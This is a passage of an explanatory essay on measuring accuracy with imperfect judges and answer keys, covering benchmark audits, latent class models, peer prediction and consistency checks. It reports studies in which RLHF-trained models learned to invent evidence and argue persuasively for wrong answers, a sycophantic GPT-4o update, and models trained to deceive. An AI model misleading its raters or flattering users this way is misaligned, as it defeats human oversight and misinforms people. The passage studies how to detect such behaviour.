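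The scores bunch together because the formula is equivalent to (1 − q) + (2q − 1)a, so each point of true accuracy adds only 2q − 1 points to the score. When q is 0.8, that is 0.6 points, and the stronger system's 15-point lead shrinks to 9. Every system scores 0.5 if the judge guesses at random (q = 0.5), and better systems score lower if the judge is wrong more often than right.

An evaluator who knows q can undo the distortion:

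a = (measured score − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

A score of 0.77 then gives back the true accuracy of 0.95. But this requires a good estimate of q, and the errors must be independent. If the judge is actually right 75 per cent of the time, a system with an accuracy of 0.80 will score 0.65. An evaluator who still believes that q is 0.8 will then estimate the system's accuracy as 0.75.

Shared errors cause more trouble. Let c be the share of questions that both the system and the judge get wrong. The measured score is then a + q − 1 + 2c, however their errors are related. If the system and judge are each right 80 per cent of the time, the score ranges from 0.60 when they share no mistakes to 1.00 when they share all of them. A perfect system would score 0.80, so the flawed system scores higher once the judge shares more than half of its mistakes. Language models trained on a profession's writings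 could plausibly come close to that level of overlap on questions where the profession itself is mistaken.

Questions with more than two possible answers reduce the number of undeserved marks, because the system and the judge may choose different wrong answers. With four equally tempting options, the systems in the table would score about 0.65 and 0.76. The perfect system would still score 0.80, because it loses a mark whenever the judge is wrong.

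Rushby made a related point without the algebra. In fields where experts agree with each other only 70 per cent of the time, he wrote, it is inappropriate to expect a system to agree with any one expert 90 per cent of the time. On two-answer questions, two equally accurate experts with independent errors would agree that often if each was right about 82 per cent of the time. A perfect system would then score 82 per cent against either of them, and a system that reached 90 would have to share some of that expert's mistakes. (MYCIN's meningitis judges agreed even less often than Rushby's experts.)

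Using a single value of q is a simplification, because judges are usually worse on harder questions. Suppose a judge is right on 95 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones. Two systems both answer the easy questions perfectly, but one gets 60 per cent of the hard ones right and the other 90 per cent. On the hard questions they score 0.52 and 0.58, so a true gap of 30 points appears as 6. If the test consists mostly of easy questions, those 6 points will barely affect the total. O'Keefe and O'Leary called figures such as "90% correct" meaningless, because they depend on which cases the evaluator chose.

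The history of R1, a program that specified the components of VAX computers, shows how easy test cases can make a system look more expert than it is. According to Rushby, the plan was for 12 experts to examine its work on 50 orders at a time. In practice they got the last ten orders received, many of them trivial. After five such rounds, the developers considered R1 expert enough for routine use. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them. Some of those changes may have been matters of taste, because the experts also disagreed among themselves about how a machine should be configured.

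### When experts write the answers in advance

An answer key can contain errors even when specialists take their time over each answer and other specialists check it before any system takes the test. The key is still a record of what experts believed, and its errors affect scores in the same way as a live judge's. Three recent audits found many such errors in well-known tests of language models. The evaluators chose which items to check in different ways, which affects what their error percentages mean.

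A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so checking an answer by solving the problem again is slow. Epoch AI reviewed the whole collection, using AI assistance to pick out suspect problems, which people then examined. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, and the error rate was slightly lower in the research-level tier (19 of 50) than among the other problems (128 of 300).

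Models' scores rose after the correction while their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements. We would expect this if the errors had affected all the models alike. A model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key by accident, so errors in the key mostly lower scores. If a third of the key's answers had been wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67 per cent.

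Using AI to find the errors makes the review less independent. Human reviewers can dismiss a false alarm, but they are less likely to discover an error that no model flagged, such as one that both the reviewing models and the person who wrote the answer would make.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair faults in real software, drawn from 12 open-source projects. The answer key for each problem is a set of automated tests that the repaired program must pass. In 2024, three human engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes a new audit of only part of this set, the 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that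 rejected correct repairs.

That percentage applies to problems that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is one reason a model might fail. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full 500. The share could be higher, because nobody re-examined the 362 problems outside the audit. Some of those may have tests that pass a faulty repair, and an audit that starts from a model's failures will tend to miss them.

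OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original human repairs, presumably because the models had seen them in training. This is close to the last row of the table above. If a test accepts only the repair its author had in mind, a model can pass by having memorised that repair, while one that works out a different but sound repair fails. Higher scores on the benchmark may then be due more to improved recall than to improved programming ability.

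OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The company later audited it too and found that about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks were broken, as NeuronFeed reports in *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Overly strict tests were again among the causes.

The third audit concerned Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from specialists in many subjects. In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, reviewed its text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence about each answer, and human specialists checked a sample. FutureHouse reported that published research directly conflicted with about 29 per cent of the answers. The exam's organisers later had experts review a similar group of questions and arrived at about 18 per cent.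 Published research can be wrong, and specialists sometimes disagree about what it shows, so neither figure is a plain count of errors.

FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had collected the questions. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models had failed to answer it, and they did not require reviewers to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Accepting only questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and that the models answer 90 per cent of the sound ones correctly. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 per cent of the submissions to 34 per cent of the exam. As models improve, fewer sound questions survive and the share of faulty ones grows, unless the reviewing improves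 as well.

Some tests can be graded without an answer key. For a recent set of ten hard mathematics problems, Harvard FAS reports that two or three referees read each AI answer and graded it as a journal might, from essentially flawless to rejected. They noted separately whether the faults were in the mathematics or the citations. Referees who read the whole argument can accept a sound method that no one foresaw, but they can also be persuaded by an unsound one.

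### Approval without accuracy

So far, the judge's accuracy has been a fixed number. In practice it can depend on the system, because some wrong answers are easier to see through than others. It helps to divide q into two rates. Let s be the share of right answers that the judge approves, and f the share of wrong answers that the judge approves by mistake. Then:

approval = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Suppose a system is right half the time, and the judge approves 80 per cent of its right answers (s = 0.8) and 20 per cent of its wrong ones (f = 0.2). The judge then approves 50 per cent of its answers overall. If the developers raise its accuracy to 70 per cent, approval rises to 62 per cent. But approval also rises to 62 per cent if accuracy stays the same and the wrong answers become more convincing, raising f to 0.44. A judge who has only the approval rate cannot tell which change occurred.

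Developers can cause the second change without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people rate a model's answers, and training reinforces whatever habits earn high ratings, whether or not they make the answers more accurate. Being right is the surest way to earn a high rating when judges catch most errors, but sounding right may be easier when they miss many.

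Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The researchers had the true answers, so they could measure the accuracy of both the judges and the models. After training, people approved more answers, but the models were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and by 18.3 points for the programs.

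The trained models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to defend those answers with coherent arguments. Some of their faulty programs passed the simple checks that people were likely to try, and were harder to read. The judges might have caught more of this with more time. But many paid raters work under similar time limits, and extra time may not help much on a task that is beyond the judges' ability.

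Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, among other changes, and that this had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

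Experiments have since confirmed that people reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss personal conflicts with models that either sided with them or did not. Participants rated the responses that took their side as higher in quality and trusted those models more. Personal advice rarely has a correct answer, so the experiments measured what raters like rather than how often they miss errors. The results do suggest that raters who are in the wrong would tend to overrate responses that agree with them.

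In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Special training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate. The more persuasive models put more information into their arguments, which few participants would have been able to check during a conversation.

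In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experiments measured changes in people's opinions and donations, and nobody in them was grading answers for correctness. People told to look for errors may be harder to sway than people simply having a conversation. A system may also be persuasive because it is right. The results therefore don't give a value for f, but they make it risky to assume that f will stay the same from one generation of models to the next. Evaluators can measure f only on questions whose answers they already know.

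## Can accuracy be estimated from judges who disagree, with no answer key?

Evaluators can estimate how accurate judges are without an answer key, provided the judges make their errors independently. Such judges agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same truth. Two accurate judges will therefore agree often, while a judge who guesses will agree with the others no more often than chance predicts. Statisticians call a model built on this idea a latent class model, because each item's true class, such as "right" or "wrong", is latent, meaning that nobody observes it.

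### Three judges and their agreement rates

Suppose three judges mark a system's answers as right or wrong. Judge 1's verdict is correct with probability p1, whether the answer is right or wrong, and p2 and p3 are the same figures for the other two. If judges 1 and 2 err independently, they agree at the rate already worked out for a system and an imperfect judge:

agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

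Let c12 be twice this agreement rate minus 1. The formula then simplifies to:

c12 = (2p1 − 1) × (2p2 − 1)

For a perfect judge 2p − 1 equals 1, and for a judge who tosses a coin it equals 0. Suppose the evaluator observes these agreement rates:

| Pair of judges | Agreement rate | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

To isolate judge 1, the evaluator multiplies the two values of c that involve judge 1 and divides by the one that doesn't:

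(2p1 − 1)² = c12 × c13 / c23 = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p1 − 1 is 0.8, and judge 1 is correct 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for judge 2 and 70 per cent for judge 3.

Two judges would not have been enough to estimate accuracy. An agreement rate of 74 per cent could come from judges who are right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, or from a perfect judge and one who is right 74 per cent of the time. An evaluator who has only an average agreement rate must assume something more, such as that all the judges are equally accurate. If MYCIN's meningitis judges were equally accurate and their errors were independent, their 59.1 per cent agreement would mean that each was right about 71 per cent of the time.

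The estimates are also stable only if the judges mark many answers. Suppose the three judges had marked only 100 answers, and judges 2 and 3 had agreed on 58 of them instead of 62, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Judge 1's estimated accuracy would jump from 0.90 to 0.99. With 57 agreements it would exceed 1, which is impossible.

### Guess, score, revise

The calculation above assumes that a judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers. Real judges may be lenient or severe. Dawid and Skene (1979), who were concerned with clinicians recording different findings for the same patient, published a method that allows for this and works with any number of judges and possible answers. For each judge it estimates a table of how often the judge gives each verdict when each answer is the true one. It also estimates how common each true answer is. The procedure has four steps:

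1. Guess the true answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out each judge's error rates from them.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item, so that accurate judges count for more.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

We can illustrate the process with the three judges, keeping their equal error rates and assuming that right and wrong answers are equally common. Judge 1 agrees with the majority on 89 per cent of answers, judge 2 on 85 and judge 3 on 77. These first estimates are too high for the two weaker judges, partly because each judge's own vote helps to decide the majority. Step 3 no longer treats the majority as certainly right. Where judges 2 and 3 have outvoted judge 1, the probability that they are right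 is now only 0.70. The next round of estimates is 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and further rounds slowly approach the true 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

At those values, judges 2 and 3 are right only 51 per cent of the time when they outvote judge 1. Combining all three verdicts gives the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time, hardly better than judge 1 alone. In this example the method is much more useful for finding the best judge than for improving on that judge's answers.

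### Two judges and two populations

Hui and Walter (1980) worked out when two judges, in their case medical tests, are enough to estimate accuracy without an answer key. Both tests must be applied to people from two populations, and the disease must be more common in one population than in the other. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations. The two tests must also err independently, given whether the person has the disease.

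This works because two populations provide as many independent figures as there are unknowns. Each test can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, so the two tests have four error rates. The share of people with the disease in each population brings the total to six unknowns. The results in each population fall into four groups (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement). The four shares must add up to 1, so each population provides three independent figures, and two populations provide six. A single population would provide three figures for five unknowns. If the disease were equally common in both populations, the second would add no new information.

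An evaluator could use two judges as the tests and two systems' answers as the populations, if one system is right more often than the other. The weak point is the requirement that each judge's error rates be the same for both systems. If the better system's wrong answers are also more convincing, as training on human ratings can make them, the judges will miss more of its errors, which violates this requirement. Using easy and hard questions as the two populations has the same problem, because judges are usually worse on the hard ones.

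### When judges share their errors

All these calculations depend on independence. Suppose that judges 1 and 2 trained at the same hospital and share some mistaken beliefs. Their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8, but they are now both wrong about 5 per cent of the answers instead of the 2 per cent that independence would produce. Their agreement rate rises from 0.74 to 0.80, and c12 from 0.48 to 0.60:

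(2p1 − 1)² = 0.60 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.80

The formula then estimates judge 1's accuracy at about 0.95 and judge 2's at about 0.84. Its estimate for judge 3 falls from 0.70 to 0.68, even though judge 3's verdicts have not changed. If judge 2 copied all of judge 1's verdicts, the formula would estimate that both were perfectly accurate.

The three agreement rates can't reveal the mistake, because almost any three rates produce plausible accuracies. A fourth judge helps because there are then six agreement rates, which must fit only four accuracies. If the errors are independent, c12 × c34 should equal c13 × c24, apart from sampling error. A clear difference between the products shows that some judges share errors.

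Even this check can miss an error that all the judges learned from the same source. Suppose a profession has a settled view on every question, the view is right 90 per cent of the time, and each judge independently reports it 90 per cent of the time. The judges' verdicts are then independent given the profession's view, so their agreement rates fit the model perfectly. The model estimates each judge's accuracy as 0.90, when it is actually 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

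Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the evaluator drops the assumption of independence altogether, any share of right answers, from none to all, could fit the panel's verdicts. The panel might approve right and wrong answers in exactly the same patterns, in which case its verdicts would carry no information about correctness. Assuming that right answers get at least as many approvals as wrong ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal.

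What does help is outside evidence about the judges. Suppose a test with known answers has established that a panel approves at least a share a of right answers and rejects at least a share b of wrong ones. If the panel approves a share w of a system's answers, then, as Chen and colleagues show, the system's accuracy must lie between two limits however the judges' errors are related:

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ accuracy ≤ w / a

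With w = 0.70, a = 0.90 and b = 0.80, the system is right between 62.5 and 77.8 per cent of the time. This range is wide, and it holds only if the judges perform as well on the new questions as on the ones with known answers.

### Labels that flip

Even when errors are independent, a latent class model also has two solutions, and it is impossible to tell from the verdicts alone which is correct. Swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout turns one solution into the other, so judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

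When agreement rates fit two sets of accuracies, evaluators usually choose between them by assuming that most judges do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, applied Dawid and Skene's method to language models and chose the labels that agreed better with the majority vote. This selects the wrong set if most of the judges are worse than chance. Suppose the true accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The agreement rates also fit 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, so the usual assumption selects this second set and wrongly rates the third judge as the least accurate.

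Competent people are unlikely to do worse than chance over a whole test, but they may do so on a set of misleading questions. An evaluator who picks hard cases because experts got them wrong is collecting such a set.

### Latent class models with model graders

Panels of model graders can supply the many verdicts that these methods need. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared Dawid and Skene's method with a plain average for combining five models' ratings of news summaries, conversational replies and translations. Ahn measured how closely each method's ranking matched that of human raters, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match.

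| Material (number of items) | Plain average, all items | Dawid and Skene, all items | Plain average, 50 items | Dawid and Skene, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (1,600) | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| Replies (360) | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.678 |
| Translations (19,725) | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.402 | 0.399 |

Estimating the judges' error rates helped on the full sets, but most of the gain disappeared with only 50 items, and on translations the method did slightly worse than the average. On a five-point scale, each judge's error table has 25 cells, and 50 items leave most of them nearly empty. Ahn's own method describes each judge with only five figures, one for reliability and four for how the judge uses the scale. It scored 0.550, 0.696 and 0.409 on the sets of 50. The reference was a set of human ratings, so these results show only which method comes closest to human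 opinion.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions rather than grade answers, so they could compare the results with an answer key. One of their methods estimates the models' accuracies by fitting them to how often each pair of models agrees, much as in the three-judge example. It then gives each model a weighted vote. For questions with two options, the best weight is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. Judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the two weaker judges together would narrowly outvote the strongest.

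On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, weighting four strong models this way gave 90.4 per cent correct answers, compared with 89.3 for a simple majority. The best single model scored 91.0, but an evaluator without the answers would not have known which one that was. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote was right 24.8 per cent of the time and the majority 17.2, while random guessing among four options would score 25. Low scores were inevitable on questions selected for the models' errors, but evaluators most need help on these questions.

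Two more studies found that model graders share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine were equivalent to about two. Like Kim and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' errors on a small set of trusted examples.

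Asking one language model the same question many times does not create independent judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a latent class model that allows for correlation between the repeated answers. This method does not need known answers if the language model accepts true cases much more often than false ones, but its estimates are more prone to error if the assumed form of the correlation is wrong.

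### Cultural consensus and the highway handbook

Anthropologists use almost the same mathematics to study shared beliefs, in a method called cultural consensus analysis that Romney, Weller and Batchelder set out in 1986. A researcher might ask villagers true-or-false questions about which illnesses are contagious, without knowing what people in the village believe. The model assumes that each person knows the local answer to a share D of the questions, called their "cultural competence", and guesses the rest. That person's accuracy is then p = D + (1 − D) / 2, so D = 2p − 1. Judge 1 in the earlier example, with an accuracy of 0.9, would have a cultural competence of 0.8.

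For an anthropologist, the correct answer is whatever the culture believes, so agreement is evidence of being right. The US Federal Highway Administration's draft *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995) used the approach for a different purpose, to check whether the knowledge in an expert system was true.

The handbook's version is simpler than the anthropologists' and does not estimate anyone's competence. The developers turn items from the system's knowledge base into true-or-false statements. They scatter these among other statements on the same subject, about half of them false, so that the experts can't tell which answer the developers expect. They also instruct the experts to mark a statement false if it is not always true, which helps to catch rules that are too broad. If N experts all mark an item true, the handbook assigns it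 a confidence level of:

1 − 1 / 2^N

For four experts this is 93.75 per cent (misprinted as 94.75 in the handbook's table), and the handbook treats this as reasonable validation. The figure is 99.2 per cent for seven experts and 96.5 per cent for eight experts, one of whom dissents.

These percentages give the chance that N people tossing coins would fail to agree unanimously that an item is true. A high figure is evidence against guessing, but it is not the probability that the item is correct. Suppose 90 per cent of a profession holds a false belief. Four experts picked at random would all endorse it 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), and each time the formula would give 93.75 per cent confidence. More items are also likely to pass by luck when many are tested. PAMEX, a road-maintenance program that the agency analysed, had 327 rules. If four experts had tossed a coin over each one, about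 20 rules would have passed.

The handbook does allow for disagreement over basic approach. It tells developers to compare the experts' patterns of answers and look for clusters. If they find more than one, they may choose the cluster that gets the best results, build a separate subsystem for each approach, or ask whether the profession agrees enough for an expert system to be worth building. They may also discard an outlier whose school of thought has few followers.

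Discarding outliers is risky when the whole profession is wrong. Before the 1980s, nearly all physicians would have marked the statement "A bacterium causes most stomach ulcers" false. A physician who marked it true would have been right, but also an outlier. The handbook permits excluding outliers only if the mainstream approach solves the problems the system is meant for. This safeguard is sensible, but it requires evidence about results, which the experts' agreement can't supply. Cultural consensus analysis measures how well a person knows what the profession believes, so when that belief is false, the people it rates most competent are the most likely to be wrong.

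### Scoring judges by each other's answers

The methods so far take the verdicts as given, but judges may report something other than their real opinion, perhaps because they are in a hurry or don't want to look eccentric. An evaluator with an answer key could reward correct verdicts. Rewarding agreement is the obvious substitute when there is no key, but it encourages judges to say what they expect the others to say.

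Peer prediction rewards a judge according to how the judge's answer helps to predict the answers of others. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004. Each judge gives a verdict and also estimates what share of the panel will give each verdict. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, state the scoring rule, which has two parts:

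information score = ln(actual share giving the judge's verdict / predicted share)

prediction score = sum over all verdicts of: actual share × ln(judge's own prediction / actual share)

The predicted share in the information score is the geometric mean of all the judges' predictions. A judge's total is the information score plus the prediction score, and the evaluator can choose how much weight to give the prediction score. If the two scores have equal weight, the judges' totals add up to zero.

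Suppose every judge predicts that 25 per cent of the panel will reject a prescription, and 40 per cent do. A judge who rejected it has an information score of ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, because rejection was more common than the panel expected. A judge who approved it has a score of ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. Both have the same prediction score, about −0.05, because they made the same inaccurate forecast. The judges in the minority therefore score higher overall, which could not happen under a rule that rewarded agreement.

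Judges do best by reporting honestly because each judge's own opinion is evidence about what others think. A judge who thinks the prescription unsafe has one more reason than the others to believe that people will reject it. That judge should therefore expect rejection to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts, and will expect the highest score from reporting a rejection.

This argument depends on strong assumptions. The judges must start with the same beliefs about how opinion is likely to divide, and each opinion must be an independent draw from that division. A judge's own opinion must affect what opinions the judge expects others to hold. The panel must be large, and every judge must try to maximise the expected score. Eight specialists from rival schools of thought would violate at least two of these conditions.

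The flipped-label problem also appears here, because honest reporting is not the only stable outcome. If all judges report the opposite of their opinions and predict accordingly, they get the same scores as if they were honest. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different reward, but its proof has a similar exception for answers that are a permutation of the truth.

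The truth serum rewards sincerity, but a sincere judge may be wrong. Prelec and colleagues later proposed a rule meant to find the correct answer by selecting the option that is more popular than people predicted. In their well-known example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most people to say yes. "No" then gets more votes than predicted, so the rule selects it even though it is the minority answer. The rule depends on an informed minority who know that their view is unusual, so it can't correct an error that the whole profession shares.

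Ai and colleagues proved that this "surprisingly popular" rule does worse on average than majority voting in their setting, where all the models beat chance and err independently. In a simulation with four models of 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent accuracy and two options per question, the rule was right 79.9 per cent of the time and majority voting 85.1 per cent. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in human crowds. Their version calculated the predictions of other models' answers from how often the models had agreed on other questions. A model therefore could not predict that the others would tend to get a particular question wrong, so the result does not show how the rule would perform if the models made their own predictions.

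### Peer prediction on language models

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train a small language model, SmolLM3-3B, to stop giving in to users. For each of 800 true-or-false questions, the prompt included a user's opinion, and the model produced 64 responses, which the researchers treated as a panel. Each response contained an answer and a prediction, and training reinforced the responses with higher scores. Before training, a user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23 per cent of the test questions, and afterwards on 4 per cent. Accuracy when the prompt included an opinion rose from 80 to 93 per cent, although the training used no answer key.

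The test set had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once. In two other runs, one without the prediction score and one with a different model, the responses became unanimous. A unanimous panel that predicts its own unanimity scores zero, so the training had nothing to reinforce. A simpler rule that rewards rare answers more, without asking for predictions, worked about as well as the truth serum. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra reward for rarity produced the improvement. The method is designed to elicit what the model believes, so it can recover knowledge hidden by flattery but can't correct the model's mistaken beliefs.

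Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to evaluation itself. Several models answer the same question at length. A separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second answer earns:

ln(probability after reading it) − ln(probability before)

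If reading it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is 0.69, and if it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69. This does not require the predicting model to identify the right answer.

The researchers tested this on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, using the known answers only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retrained model regained most of its lost accuracy. The model that made the predictions had only 135 million parameters.

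Weak predictors often worked better than strong ones. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, an honest 3-billion-parameter model outscored a copy told to deceive on 80 per cent of questions. When a 7-billion-parameter model made predictions about two copies of itself, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one only 53 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor can work out much of the answer alone, so another model's honesty makes less difference to its predictions. But when they asked small models to grade deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size directly, the grades were worse than random.

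The failures are as informative as the successes. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up half or more of a group of four. A much smaller predictor held up better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. In a separate comparison of individual answers, scores from a 7-billion-parameter predictor had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, while direct grading by a model of that size reached 0.24. (Such correlations tend to be low because an answer is simply right or wrong.)

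Results also varied by subject, with a correlation between average scores and average accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction may work well in mathematics because correct reasoning helps to predict other people's results, including their likely mistakes. In subjects where models hold different background assumptions, an answer can be useful for predicting what others will say even if it is false. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers to choose which one to use.

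## What errors can be found without knowing the right answer?

An evaluator can sometimes prove that a system has made a mistake without a judge, a panel or an answer key. Testing a program requires an oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs non-testable if they had no oracle or if using one would take far too much work. When a program has no oracle, it is often because people wrote it to find an answer they didn't have.

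For a program whose answers are hard to check, Weyuker suggested comparing it with an independently written one, testing it on simple cases with known answers, and at least rejecting implausible results. These methods are weaker for expert systems. A second system may make the same mistakes, success on simple cases may not carry over to hard ones, and wrong advice often looks plausible.

Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Chen, Shing Cheung and Shiu Ming Yiu introduced in 1998, checks relations between a program's answers instead of the answers themselves. For example, the sine of any angle x equals the sine of π − x. If a program gives 0.932 for an angle of 1.2 radians and 0.912 for π − 1.2, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without looking up the correct sine. But a program that always returned twice the correct sine would pass this check.

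A medical relation might concern a drug that the kidneys remove from the blood. If a patient's kidneys worked less well and nothing else changed, the right dose would be the same or lower. The tester runs a patient's record through the program, then runs a copy with lower kidney function. If the recommended dose rises from 500 to 750 milligrams, at least one of the doses is wrong. Someone with medical knowledge has to supply the relation, but physicians who disagree about the right dose may still agree about which way it should move.

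### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it won't. If the true probability is p, the two errors are 0.6 − p and 0.6 − (1 − p). They add up to 0.2 whatever p is, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong by 0.1 or more.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, extend this to any number of related forecasts by treating probabilities as betting odds. They use Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it fits some probability distribution, exactly when no combination of bets against it is certain to profit. In the example, a bettor could sell half a bet on the event and half a bet on its negation, collecting 0.3 for each and paying out 0.5 in either case, for a certain profit of 0.1. The largest certain profit per unit staked always equals the smallest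 possible error in the worst forecast.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 lower. Even if that gap is split evenly among the three forecasts, each is wrong by about 0.011, so at least one must be wrong by at least that much.

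The evaluator can count some errors in yes-or-no answers. Suppose a system answers 500 questions and their exact opposites, and gives the same reply to both questions in 60 pairs. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, while the other 440 each contain two right answers or two wrong ones. The system's accuracy over all 1,000 answers is therefore between 6 and 94 per cent.

A set of k contradictory pairs contains at least k wrong answers, provided no answer belongs to more than one pair. If pairs share answers, the number of pairs can overstate the number of errors, because a single wrong answer may contradict 20 right ones. To get the minimum number of wrong answers, the evaluator then has to find the smallest set of answers whose removal would leave no contradictions.

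Contradictions therefore set an upper limit on a system's accuracy but almost no lower limit. A system that never contradicts itself could be right about everything or nothing. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent. These forecasts are coherent but almost always wrong. A diagnostic program would be equally coherent if it gave every patient a 100 per cent chance of having lupus and no chance of having any other disease.

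Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a system's answers pass de Finetti's test, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. The answers fit some coherent set of beliefs, though those beliefs may be terrible.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed consistency checks for systems that may be better than any available judge. Their clearest case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No human can reliably judge whether one of these scores is right, but even an amateur knows that some pairs of positions must have the same score.

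| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Evaluation changed by more than 0.1 | Evaluation changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

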